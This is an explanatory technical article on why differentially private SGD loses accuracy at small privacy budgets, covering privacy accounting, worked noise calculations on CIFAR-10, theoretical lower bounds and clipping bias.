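# Why DP-SGD loses accuracy at very small privacy budgets, and the fixes that have been tried

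## What DP-SGD does and how far accuracy falls as epsilon shrinks

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is the standard method for training a neural network with a mathematical limit on what the finished model can reveal about any single training record. It is a small change to ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a random batch of training examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest), and moves the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, a short way in the opposite direction. DP-SGD caps how much each example can contribute to a move, then adds random noise to the sum of the contributions. These changes reduce accuracy, and accuracy falls further as the privacy guarantee gets stronger.

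Abadi, McMahan and colleagues gave DP-SGD its present form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), building on earlier work that included a 2013 paper by Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate. They were concerned that a neural network can store details of its training data, and they cite an attack by Fredrikson and colleagues that recovered face images from a facial recognition system. They designed their method to protect against a stronger attacker, who has the model's parameters, knows exactly how it was trained, and may even control every training record except the one being protected.

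### What ε and δ guarantee

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a randomised procedure. Call the procedure M, and take two datasets D and D′ that match except that one of them contains a single record the other lacks. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here M is the whole training run and its output is the trained model. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If δ is zero, no model can be more than e^ε times as likely to come out of training with the record as without it. Either dataset can be D, so the same limit applies to how much more likely a model can be without the record than with it.

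By Bayes' rule, this guarantee limits how much an observer can learn about whether a particular person's record was in the data. Seeing the model can multiply the observer's prior odds by at most e^ε, which is about 2,981 at ε = 8, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 1.1 at ε = 0.1. An observer who starts out 1% sure that the record was included could become at most 97% sure at ε = 8, 2.7% sure at ε = 1 and 1.1% sure at ε = 0.1. These are proven worst-case limits, and a real attacker may learn much less, though that isn't guaranteed.

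The second number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for failure of the ε bound. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical survey from Google, explains the usual rule that δ should be far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. In the worst case, each record has a probability δ of being completely exposed, so the expected number of exposed records is δn. With the common choice of δ = 0.00001 and a training set of 50,000 images, that is half a record, so δ is below 1/n but not far below it. DP-SGD's noise avoids this worst case. When its ε bound fails, a looser bound with a larger ε still holds, so the whole dataset is not exposed at once.

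Two ε values are comparable only if they use the same definition of neighbouring datasets and the same unit of privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues note that, at the same ε, a guarantee against replacing a record is roughly twice as strong as one against adding or removing a record. The unit of privacy is what counts as a record, and in most DP-SGD results it is one training example. If a person contributed k examples, the guarantee for that person weakens to kε, and δ grows by a factor of k·e^(kε). In an example from their survey, a run with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per example gives a user with 20 examples only ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

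### One step of DP-SGD

Making a numerical result f private requires knowing its sensitivity, the most that a single record can change it. This is the largest possible length of f(D) − f(D′) over all neighbouring datasets D and D′. The Gaussian mechanism releases f(D) plus normally distributed noise whose standard deviation in every coordinate is σ times the sensitivity. For one release with ε below 1, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε is enough, so dividing ε by ten at the same δ multiplies this noise by ten.

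In principle, one could train normally and add noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues rejected this because nobody has a useful, tight estimate of how much a neural network's final parameters depend on one example, and noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model. They add noise to each gradient instead. This is sufficient because the total privacy loss from several private releases can be bounded, and further computation on a private release can't weaken its guarantee. The final parameters are computed from the noisy gradients, so they are private too.

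Let n be the dataset size, B the batch size, C the clipping threshold, σ the noise multiplier, θ the parameters and η the learning rate, which scales each update. One step runs as follows.

1. Sample. Include each of the n examples in the batch independently with probability q = B/n. The batch therefore has B examples on average, with some variation.
2. Compute per-example gradients. For each example xᵢ in the batch, find gᵢ = ∇L(θ, xᵢ), the gradient of the loss L on that example alone.
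3. Clip. Replace gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). A gradient no longer than C stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length C without changing direction.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add noise drawn from N(0, σ²C²I), which means an independent normal draw with standard deviation σC for every parameter.
6. Divide by B to get the noisy average g̃.
7. Update: θ ← θ − ηg̃.

Clipping makes the sensitivity finite. A raw gradient can be arbitrarily long, but after step 3 one example can change the sum by at most C, and the noise in step 5 is proportional to C. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that some authors write σ for the product σC, which is the noise's standard deviation, instead of for the ratio of that standard deviation to C. Putting that value into a privacy calculation that expects the ratio will give the wrong ε.

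A toy case with two parameters, three examples and C = 1 shows the arithmetic.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | 2 | (−1, 0) |
| Sum | (1, 4.5) | | (−0.4, 1.3) |

Removing example 1 subtracts (0.6, 0.8) from the clipped sum, leaving (−1, 0.5). The sum moves a distance of exactly 1, which is C. Without clipping, it would have moved by 5.

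Now let σ = 1 and suppose the two noise draws are 0.9 and −0.7. The noisy sum is (0.5, 0.6), and dividing by three gives (0.17, 0.20). With η = 0.5 and starting parameters (1, 1), the step ends at (0.92, 0.90). Ordinary SGD would have used the true average, (0.33, 1.5), and ended at (0.83, 0.25).

Clipping and noise both distorted the gradient here. Clipping alone turned the first coordinate of the sum from 1 to −0.4, because it shrank example 1 much more than example 3, whose first coordinate has the opposite sign. This is an example of clipping bias, the systematic gap between the average clipped gradient and the true average. The noise then happened to push the coordinate back above zero. A smaller budget requires a larger σ, and at σ = 5 the same two noise draws become 4.5 and −3.5. The noisy average is then (1.37, −0.73), and the second parameter rises to 1.37, although every example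 in the batch would have lowered it or left it unchanged.

Computing per-example gradients also slows training, since ordinary training software computes only the gradient of the whole batch. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) reports that an image classifier on one A100 graphics processor took 90.61 seconds per pass over the data with DP-SGD, against 10.62 seconds with SGD.

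### How far accuracy falls

The first results made the loss of accuracy look modest. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, Abadi and colleagues reached 97% accuracy at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5, all with δ = 0.00001. The same simple network reached 98.30% without privacy. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, a harder task with 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes such as ships, cats and dogs. Accuracy there was 73% at ε = 8, 70% at ε = 4 and 67% at ε = 2, against about 80% without privacy, even though the convolutional layers, which pick out visual features, had already been trained on a similar dataset, CIFAR-100, which the team treated as public. These figures are now out of date, but CIFAR-10 became the usual test in later work.

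Bao and Bindschaedler give a cleaner view of the fall in accuracy, as they reran recent methods together with a common baseline. The baseline uses plain DP-SGD to train a WRN-16-4, a 16-layer wide residual convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 from random initial parameters with no outside data. Training lasted 200 passes over the data, with a batch size of 4,096, C = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Each figure is the mean of three runs, and random guessing would score 10%.

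| ε | Most an observer's odds can grow | Test accuracy | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,981 times | 71.68% | 61.68 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 52.75% | 42.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 47.00% | 37.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 32.19% | 22.19 |

At ε = 1 the network misclassifies almost half the test images. At ε = 0.1 it misclassifies two thirds, and its advantage over guessing is about a third of what it was at ε = 8. Accuracy falls steadily, by about 6.3 points per halving of ε between 8 and 1, 5.75 between 1 and 0.5, and about 6.4 between 0.5 and 0.1. The rate of decline barely changes around ε = 1, though that value may seem like a threshold because of what e^ε means to an observer.

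Some of the accuracy loss at the smallest ε may come from the training configuration. Bao and Bindschaedler give only one, for ε = 8, and its batch size and training length may not suit ε = 0.1. Baselines also differ between configurations by more than many published improvements. In a separate experiment, Bao and Bindschaedler trained a WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-10 with 500 random seeds and got average accuracies of 66.56% at ε = 8 and 42.45% at ε = 1, compared with 77.56% for SGD without privacy. The ε = 1 average differs by ten points from the paper's other ε = 1 baseline, which is a good reason to compare a new method only with a baseline from the same experiment.

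Dataset size matters as much as ε. For losses that are convex (bowl-shaped) and change at a bounded rate, Ponomareva and colleagues give the extra training error of a private method as roughly √d/(εn), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples. Under this formula, cutting ε tenfold adds as much error as discarding nine tenths of the data, and ten times as much data would offset it. Neural network losses are not convex, so the formula indicates the trend but cannot predict accuracy. It still fits the survey's advice to ask how much data and computation a model needs to work with DP, rather than whether DP will work at all. CIFAR-10's 50,000 images are few by current standards, and the table above shows how far accuracy falls with a small dataset and no public data.

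### Which budgets count as very small

Ponomareva and colleagues sort privacy budgets for machine learning into three tiers. An ε of 1 or less gives a strong formal guarantee, an ε of up to 10 gives a reasonable one, and an ε above 10 gives a weak one or effectively none. They add that analysts who release simple statistics, such as the mean of a column, typically choose an ε below 1, while deep learning practitioners have come to accept values up to 10. On this scale, a very small training budget is an ε of 1 or less, where the baseline above has already lost about 19 points of accuracy.

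Official guidance does not fix a value of ε. NIST, the US standards institute, published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which treats the unit of privacy and the variant of DP as choices that matter alongside ε. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on tests for re-identification, describes NIST's advice on ε as "loose starting points". In the interviews behind *We Need a Standard* (2025), experts named values of ε from 0.001 to 20, and several thought 4 or less ideal.

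Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, propose that the data holder first decide how far an adversary's odds of learning something sensitive may rise, and then convert that limit into ε. Under the basic definition of differential privacy, a data holder who lets the odds that a person is in the data at most triple needs an ε of about 1.1, and one who lets them grow by at most half needs about 0.4. Anyone who interprets the guarantee literally in this way soon arrives at very small budgets.

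When one person contributes several records, a budget that sounds generous per person can also be severe per example. Suppose a hospital wants ε = 8 for each patient and some patients have ten scans in the training set. Under the group rule, each scan needs ε = 0.8 and a δ about 30,000 times smaller than the patient's. Methods that protect the whole person directly can do better than this conversion.

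In practice, many users of DP accept much larger budgets. The 2020 US Census used ε = 19.61, the figure given in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026). The usual defence of large budgets is that e^ε describes a worst case. Bao and Bindschaedler point to audits of DP-SGD by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked trained models and concluded that under realistic conditions the actual protection may be stronger than the proven guarantee. This is a fair argument for preferring ε = 8 to no guarantee, but it doesn't help someone who has to promise a bound, because an audit covers only the attacks the auditors tried.

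The choice of epsilon also depends on what is feasible. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, repeats the three tiers and finds that small language models can do well within the first two. It describes such low budgets as not currently achievable in practice for large language models and image generators trained with DP.

In *A robust framework for secure cardiovascular risk prediction*, Tertulino and Alencar (2026) trained a small network with DP-SGD on 30,000 synthetic patient records, split across five simulated hospitals that shared model updates but not records. They chose ε ≈ 13.4 because, they argued, a budget below 1 typically gives an AUC of about 0.5, the score of random guessing. The network's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) was 0.84 without privacy, 0.78 at ε ≈ 13.4, and 0.65 at ε ≈ 6.6, the strictest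 budget they ran. That is a steep drop, but none of their experiments tested the claim about budgets below 1. They call budgets between 10 and 15 balanced, whereas the scale of Ponomareva and colleagues places 13.4 among budgets whose formal guarantee is weak or absent.

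## Working out how much noise a budget demands

To train a model with DP-SGD, practitioners choose the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T, then use privacy accounting to calculate the total ε for a chosen δ. To meet a fixed budget, they look for the smallest σ that keeps the total ε within it.

1. Fix ε and δ, together with the unit of privacy and the definition of neighbouring datasets.
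2. Fix the dataset size n, the batch size B and the number of steps T. This gives q = B/n.
3. Solve for σ with a formula, as a first estimate.
4. Put that σ into a numerical accountant, which is software that computes the total for the exact σ, q and T, and adjust σ until the resulting ε is at or just below the target.

The clipping threshold C does not affect the privacy guarantee, because the noise is proportional to it. The learning rate does not affect it either, since it only rescales gradients that are already private. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* that a private version of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each parameter, has the same guarantee as DP-SGD at the same σ, q and T.

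### Composition and subsampling

Every step of DP-SGD releases some information about the data, and composition rules add up these releases. Under the simplest rule the ε values add, so a total ε of 1 over 2,440 steps leaves about 0.0004 per step. This rule is far too pessimistic. An output's privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with a given record and its probability without it. The random noise makes this loss positive at some steps and negative at others, so the losses partly cancel. If one accepts a small δ, the total ε grows roughly with √T instead of T, where T is the number of steps.

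Subsampling lowers the cost further. A record that is not in the batch has no effect on that step, and an attacker does not know which batches it was in. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gave a general method for measuring this benefit. The basic result, which *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) proves in a few lines, is that a step with guarantee (ε, δ) for the batch has the guarantee (ε′, qδ) for the whole dataset, where

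ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

With q = 0.082, a step with ε = 0.1 for the batch has ε′ = 0.0086, almost twelve times smaller. A step with ε = 1 has ε′ = 0.13, but one with ε = 5 still has ε′ = 2.6. Subsampling therefore reduces ε by the largest factor when each step is already quite private, which requires a large σ.

Privacy amplification depends on how the batches are formed. If each step used the whole dataset with probability q and no data otherwise, each record would still take part with probability q, but there would be no meaningful amplification because all the records would appear together. Poisson subsampling avoids this by choosing each record independently. Shuffled batches, which most training software uses, need a separate analysis.

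*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* shows that amplifying each step and then composing the steps wastes budget. This calculation bounds the rare, large privacy losses twice, once for the Gaussian noise and once for the composition, and each bound adds a factor of about √log(1/δ). Abadi and colleagues avoided the repetition with the moments accountant, which tracks averages of the exponentiated privacy loss. These combine across steps by addition, and the total is converted to ε only at the end.

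The moments accountant gives a much smaller ε than the older composition theorem. For q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, training for 100 passes over the data gives ε = 9.34 under the older theorem and 1.26 under the moments accountant. After 400 passes, the values are 24.22 and 2.55. Taking four times as many steps roughly doubled the moments accountant's ε, consistent with the √T rule.

From this analysis Abadi and colleagues derived the rule that most later papers quote. There are constants c₁ and c₂ such that DP-SGD is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

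σ ≥ c₂ · q√(T log(1/δ)) / ε, for any ε < c₁q²T

Under this rule, halving ε doubles the noise multiplier σ, and so does quadrupling the number of steps. The rule can't be used to set σ, because the theorem does not give values for the constants.

Many users also overlook the condition on ε. The quantity q²T equals q times the number of passes over the data. For 200 passes with q = 0.082, q²T is 16.4, so the rule plausibly covers budgets of a few units and below. For one pass over 50,000 images with a batch size of 128, q²T is 0.0026, so an ε of 1 is far outside the range and the rule would give a σ that is much too small. Only a numerical accountant gives a safe value in that case.

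### Gaussian differential privacy

A second accounting method gives a formula one can solve by hand. Dong, Roth and Su introduced it in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), and Bu and colleagues applied it to Poisson-sampled DP-SGD. It measures privacy by how hard it is for an attacker who sees the output to decide whether a given record was in the data. A procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private (μ-GDP) if this decision is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean μ.

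If a fair coin decides whether the record is included, the best possible attacker guesses correctly with probability Φ(μ/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability is 50% at μ = 0 and 84% at μ = 2.

One noisy step on the full dataset is 1/σ-GDP, because one record can shift the sum by at most C and the noise has standard deviation σC. Gaussian guarantees compose exactly, by adding the squares of their μ values, so T such steps give μ = √T/σ. Random batches make each step more private but no longer exactly Gaussian. A central limit theorem then applies, much as sums of many small random quantities approach a normal distribution, and the whole run is approximately μ-GDP with

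μ = q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

When σ is large, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², and the formula reduces to μ ≈ q√T/σ. When σ is small, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is much larger than 1/σ², so the short formula underestimates μ. One MNIST run by Bu and colleagues used σ = 0.7, a batch size of 256 and 45 passes over the data. The short formula gives μ = 0.63 for this run, and the full one gives 1.13.

To connect μ to the usual budget, they use an exact conversion. A μ-GDP procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private for every ε ≥ 0, with

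δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

A user with a target ε and δ solves this equation for μ by trial and error, then rearranges the previous formula to get the noise multiplier:

σ = 1 / √(ln(1 + μ²/(q²T)))

The central limit theorem describes the limit where T grows and q√T approaches a fixed value, so at a finite T it gives an estimate of ε, not a proven bound. The estimate tends to be lower than the ε from the moments accountant, which is a proven bound. For the run above with σ = 4 and 100 passes, the estimate is ε ≈ 0.94, while the moments accountant gives 1.26. For an MNIST model with 95.0% accuracy, Bu and colleagues report 0.83 and 1.19 respectively. Each pair of values is for the same training run, so part of an apparent improvement in ε between two papers can come from using a different accountant.

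### A worked example

For example, Bao and Bindschaedler ran a baseline on CIFAR-10 using a network with about 2.7 million parameters, with n = 50,000, B = 4,096, C = 1, δ = 0.00001 and 200 passes over the data, which is about 2,440 steps. These settings give q = 0.0819, √T = 49.4 and q√T = 4.05.

For ε = 1, we first find μ by trial. If μ = 0.268, then ε/μ = 3.731 and μ/2 = 0.134. The first term of the conversion is Φ(−3.597) = 0.0001607, and the second is 2.718 × Φ(−3.865) = 0.0001508. They differ by 0.00001, which is the target δ, so μ = 0.268 is right. Then μ²/(q²T) = (0.268/4.05)² = 0.0044, which gives σ = 1/√(ln 1.0044) = 15.1.

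The same steps give σ = 2.53 at ε = 8 and σ = 124 at ε = 0.1. Cutting ε by a factor of eight, from 8 to 1, multiplies σ by six, and cutting it by a factor of ten, from 1 to 0.1, multiplies σ by 8.2. The rule σ ∝ 1/ε is therefore a good guide but slightly overstates the increase.

After DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by B, the noise in each parameter has standard deviation σC/B. The squares add up over the d parameters, so the whole noise vector has length very close to σC√d/B, where √d is about 1,643. The signal is the average clipped gradient, and its length is at most C = 1. It reaches that length only if every example in the batch has a gradient of length at least C and all the gradients point the same way.

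| ε | μ | Best attacker's success on a coin flip | σ | Noise length in one step | Noise length averaged over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.67 | 80% | 2.53 | 1.0 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 55% | 15.1 | 6.1 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.0325 | 51% | 124 | 50 | 1.0 |

Even at ε = 8, the noise in a single step is as long as the longest possible signal. It is six times as long at ε = 1 and fifty times as long at ε = 0.1. The baseline still beat random guessing at all three budgets, by 22 points even at ε = 0.1.

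### Why noise longer than the signal need not stop learning

The length of the noise is misleading because the noise is spread over 2.7 million dimensions and the signal lies along a single direction. Along the gradient, the noise has a standard deviation of only σC/B, which is 0.0006 at ε = 8, 0.004 at ε = 1 and 0.03 at ε = 0.1. A step therefore moves the parameters about the right distance along the gradient, but also a long way in random directions nearly perpendicular to it.

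Whether the random part does harm depends on the shape of the loss. Let g be the average clipped gradient, and suppose for now that it equals the true gradient, so that clipping adds no bias. Let s = σC/B, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. For a small learning rate η, the expected change in the loss over one step is approximately

−η‖g‖² + (η²/2)(gᵀHg + s² tr H)

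where tr H, the trace of H, adds up the curvature over all directions. The noise appears only in the last term. Its direct effect on the loss averages to zero, since a random push is as likely to go downhill as uphill, and what remains is the cost of being knocked sideways in a curved landscape. That cost shrinks with η², while the progress shrinks only with η. With a small enough learning rate, a step makes progress on average however large the noise is.

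The price of a small learning rate is that the model needs more steps to travel the same distance, and more steps require a larger σ. One can see where this ends by averaging over the whole run. If the signal keeps pointing the same way, T steps add up to T times its length. Independent noise vectors partly cancel, so they add up to only √T times theirs. The average noise over the run therefore has length σC√d/(B√T). Substituting σ ≈ q√T/μ, with q = B/n, gives

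C√d / (μn)

B and T cancel, leaving only the number of parameters d, the number of examples n and the budget. At δ = 0.00001, ε is between three and five times μ across the three budgets above, so the expression is proportional to √d/(nε) apart from a slowly changing factor. Ponomareva and colleagues give the same scaling for the extra training error of private methods on convex losses.

The cancellation also appears at a smaller batch size. With B = 256 and the same 200 passes, ε = 1 needs σ = 3.84. The noise in one step then has length about 25, four times as long as before, but the average over the run has length 0.125 instead of 0.123. At ε = 8 the cancellation is less exact. The formula gives σ ≈ 0.87, where the exponential term matters, and the averaged noise is about 40% longer than at B = 4,096. Experiments still find gains from large batches at small ε, which this first-order calculation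 does not explain.

The expression also gives a rough estimate of how much more data or how much smaller a network a tighter budget requires. With the same network, lowering the averaged noise at ε = 0.1 to its level at ε = 1 would take about 8.2 times as many examples, or 410,000 images instead of 50,000. Matching the level at ε = 8 would take about 2.6 million. Training fewer parameters also helps, but the noise falls only with the square root of their number, so matching the ε = 1 level this way would take a network about 68 times smaller.

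Noise stops learning when its average over the run is about as large as the average signal. At ε = 0.1, the averaged noise equals the signal even in the best case, where every clipped gradient has length C and all of them point in the same direction throughout training. Real gradients point in different directions, so their average is shorter and the noise matches it at a larger ε. If the average clipped gradient had a length of 0.1C over the run, the averaged noise would match it at an ε of about 1.25.

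Gradients also shrink as the model improves, while the noise stays the same size, so progress stalls at a level of loss set by the noise. Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, analysed DP-SGD as a continuous random process and found that, with every other setting held fixed, this level rises in proportion to 1/ε², while the speed of the initial progress does not depend on ε. The expression above is consistent with this, since s² grows as 1/ε². They confirmed the pattern on a quadratic function and on logistic regression with film reviews and Stack Overflow posts. But the best learning rate falls in proportion to ε, so someone who reuses the settings from ε = 8 at ε = 0.1 will lose more accuracy than the budget requires.

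### Lower bounds, and why the number of parameters is not the whole story

The scaling √d/(nε) is not a peculiarity of DP-SGD. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that no differentially private algorithm can do better on every convex problem. They considered losses that change at a rate of at most 1, with parameters confined to a set of diameter 1. For any (ε, δ)-private algorithm with δ well below 1/n, there is a dataset on which the average loss per example exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times

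min(1, √d/(εn))

In their hard examples, each record is a vector of length 1 with d entries, all equal to 1/√d or −1/√d, and the loss falls as the parameters align with the record. The best parameters point along the sum of all the records, so learning amounts to estimating an average. If a private algorithm could find this direction too accurately, rescaling its output would give a private estimate of the average that is more accurate than privacy allows.

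They also showed that a noisy version of stochastic gradient descent reaches the bound, apart from logarithmic factors, so changing the algorithm cannot remove the √d on such problems. For losses that curve upwards in every direction, the lower bound on the average loss becomes d/(n²ε²), the square of the previous expression, which grows as 1/ε². Neural network losses are not convex, but these bounds still apply to any method meant to work for every loss, since that includes convex ones.

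*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* gives a version of the result for averages with explicit constants. For records made of zeros and ones, with δ at most 1/(100n) and d large enough, the typical error per coordinate is at least √d/(16n(e^ε − 1)), up to a ceiling of 0.1. With n = 50,000, d = 2.7 million and ε = 0.1, this comes to 0.0195. The total error over all coordinates is therefore at least about 0.02 times the length of the longest possible record. The Gaussian noise in the table above is 1.0 on the same scale. The proof shows how the error must scale with d, n and ε, but its constant is loose, so the bound can't be used to judge how close DP-SGD is to the best possible accuracy on a given task.

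These are worst cases, in which all d directions matter equally. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) identifies a condition under which privacy reduces accuracy less. Almost all of every gradient of the loss must lie in a single k-dimensional subspace, for some k much smaller than d. The paper defines G_k as the maximum length of the part of a gradient that lies outside the best such subspace. G_0 is the ordinary bound on the gradient's length, G_d is zero, and G_k never increases as k grows. If G_k is close to zero for a small k, the loss hardly changes when the parameters move in the other d − k directions, so noise there does little damage. For convex losses, the paper uses these values to derive bounds for DP-SGD in which the accuracy lost to privacy depends on the problem's effective dimension instead of the number of parameters.

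In the worked example, if only 10,000 directions mattered, the relevant part of the averaged noise would be about 16 times shorter, with a length of 0.06 instead of 1.0 at ε = 0.1. This would help explain how the baseline reached 32% accuracy at that budget, when the full noise was as long as the largest possible signal. Abadi and colleagues saw an early hint of this when they widened their MNIST network and accuracy did not fall, although a larger network receives more noise in total. They suggested, as one possible explanation, that larger networks tolerate more noise. Neither observation measures the effective dimension of a neural network, and the theorem covers only convex losses.

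### How small σ can ever be

The calculations so far start from a budget and find σ. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, start from σ and ask how small it can be before the guarantee becomes weak. They consider one pass over the data in M shuffled batches, so that each record appears in exactly one batch, and prove that at least one of two things must hold:

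σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M), or κ ≥ (1/√8)(1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

The separation, κ, measures how far the best attacker's results lie from random guessing. It is 0 for perfect privacy and cannot exceed 0.71. At the point of greatest separation, the attacker's false alarm rate and miss rate add up to 1 − √2·κ, compared with 1 for random guessing. With 390 batches, κ is at least 0.31, so the best attacker would guess right at least 72% of the time when the two possibilities are equally likely.

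In the proof, an attacker sees every noisy update and knows the sum of all the other examples' clipped gradients in each batch. Subtracting that sum leaves M numbers, one per batch. These are all pure noise if the record was absent, but one is shifted by 1/σ standard deviations if it was present. The largest of M pure noise values is typically no more than about √(2 ln M) standard deviations, which is 3.5 for 390 batches. If 1/σ is larger than that, the shifted number tends to stand out, so the attacker only needs to look at the largest.

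For Poisson subsampling, the threshold for σ is the same, and the bound on κ is multiplied by 0.63 because the record has a 37% chance of never appearing during the pass. The theorem assumes that some record's gradient reaches the full length C. It covers a single pass, and the paper describes separation over many passes as an open problem. But further passes release more information, so they cannot strengthen the guarantee at the same σ.

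The threshold falls very slowly as the dataset grows, from about 0.24 for ImageNet (1.3 million images in batches of 256) to 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion image-text pairs. Below the threshold, the implied ε for a single pass is at least about 1. The budget is already very large at the threshold. For CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128 and σ = 0.29, Ertan and van Dijk used an independent accountant for shuffled batches and got an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25.

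A very small budget already requires far more noise than the theorem's threshold, so the bound adds no further constraint. In the worked example, a pass has about 12 batches and the threshold is σ = 0.45, while ε = 1 needs σ = 15.1. In practice, the theorem is useful for spotting implausible claims, because a run with σ well below the threshold cannot have a strong worst-case guarantee, whatever its dataset size.

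They measured how much this minimum noise reduces accuracy. An 18-layer network (ResNet-18) had these test accuracies after 25 passes over CIFAR-10 with shuffled batches.

| Batch size | σ at the threshold | Accuracy without clipping or noise | Accuracy with DP-SGD | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% | 38.8 |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% | 17.6 |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% | 6.2 |

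On AG News, a news topic classification dataset, the accuracy of a language model with about 136 million parameters fell from 91.4% to 82.6% at a batch size of 128. Ertan and van Dijk conclude that the noise floor limits accuracy no matter how long the model trains. The CIFAR-10 results support a narrower conclusion, because the accuracy loss shrinks sharply as the batch size B grows, even though σ also rises. The noise in the average gradient depends on σ/B.

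Bao and Bindschaedler's baseline supports the same point. At ε = 8 it needs a σ almost nine times larger than 0.29, but it reached 71.68% accuracy. Its batch size of 4,096 made σ/B less than a third as large, although its network and training length also differed. Ertan and van Dijk also chose the optimiser's settings for training without noise, and tuned only the clipping threshold after adding noise. A learning rate suited to noise would probably have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

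Some researchers trace DP-SGD's limit to the worst-case attacker in the standard definition of differential privacy, rather than to the algorithm itself. They suggest studying guarantees that hold with high probability over realistic data. Assuming a weaker attacker might well allow less noise, but anyone who must promise an (ε, δ) guarantee still has to use the noise level σ that the privacy accountant requires.

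## Telling damage from clipping apart from damage from noise

The average clipped gradient generally differs from the true average gradient. This difference is the clipping bias, and a larger batch does not remove it. The noise calculations above assumed it was zero. When a model does badly at a small budget, the cause may be noise, clipping bias or both. It matters which, because a larger threshold C reduces the bias but raises the noise in proportion.

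### How clipped gradients can cancel

Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, show the bias with a one-parameter model. The two training examples are −3 and 3, and the loss on each is half its squared distance from the parameter x. The per-example gradients are x + 3 and x − 3. Their average is x, so gradient descent without clipping moves x towards 0, where the average loss is lowest. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, the gradients become 1 and −1 whenever x is between −2 and 2. These average to zero, so gradient descent no longer moves x.

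| x | Gradients | True average | Clipped gradients | Clipped average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, −3 | 0 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4, −2 | 1 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5, −1 | 2 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6, 0 | 3 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |

When the model's parameter is between −2 and 2, the clipped gradients are 1 and −1, so they cancel. Without any privacy noise, a model that starts at 2 stays there, although the true gradient is 2 and the best value is 0.

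In their other example the data are −3, −3 and 9, and the best x is the mean, 1. The gradients at that point are 4, 4 and −8, which sum to zero. After clipping they are 1, 1 and −1, which average 1/3, so the next step moves x away from the best value. x keeps falling until it reaches −2.5, where two gradients of 0.5 balance a clipped gradient of −1. The loss there is 22.1, compared with 16 at the optimum. Clipping gives every distant example the same pull, so the model settles near the median of the data instead of the mean.

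Both examples already use all the data at every step, so a larger batch could not help. More generally, *Private training in quantum machine learning* (2026) splits the expected squared error of an update into parts that include the variance of the added noise and the squared length of the clipping bias. A larger batch reduces every part except the bias.

### When symmetry limits the harm

Chen and colleagues use the shape of the gradient distribution to explain why DP-SGD still works with the small clipping thresholds people use. They assume that the per-example gradients are spread symmetrically around their average g, so that g + ξ is as likely as g − ξ for every deviation ξ. Under this assumption, they prove that the sum of the two clipped gradients in each such pair never points against g, so the average clipped gradient doesn't either.

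The theorem also gives a lower bound on the progress that remains after clipping. Let p be the probability that an example's gradient lies within C/4 of the average. The expected inner product of the true gradient g and the clipped gradient is at least p‖g‖² when ‖g‖ is at most ¾C, and at least ¾pC‖g‖ when it is larger. The example with data at −3 and 3 is symmetric, but both gradients lie 3 away from the average, so p is zero and the model stalls. Symmetry therefore protects against drifting in the wrong direction, but a model can still slow down or stop if C is small compared with the spread of the gradients.

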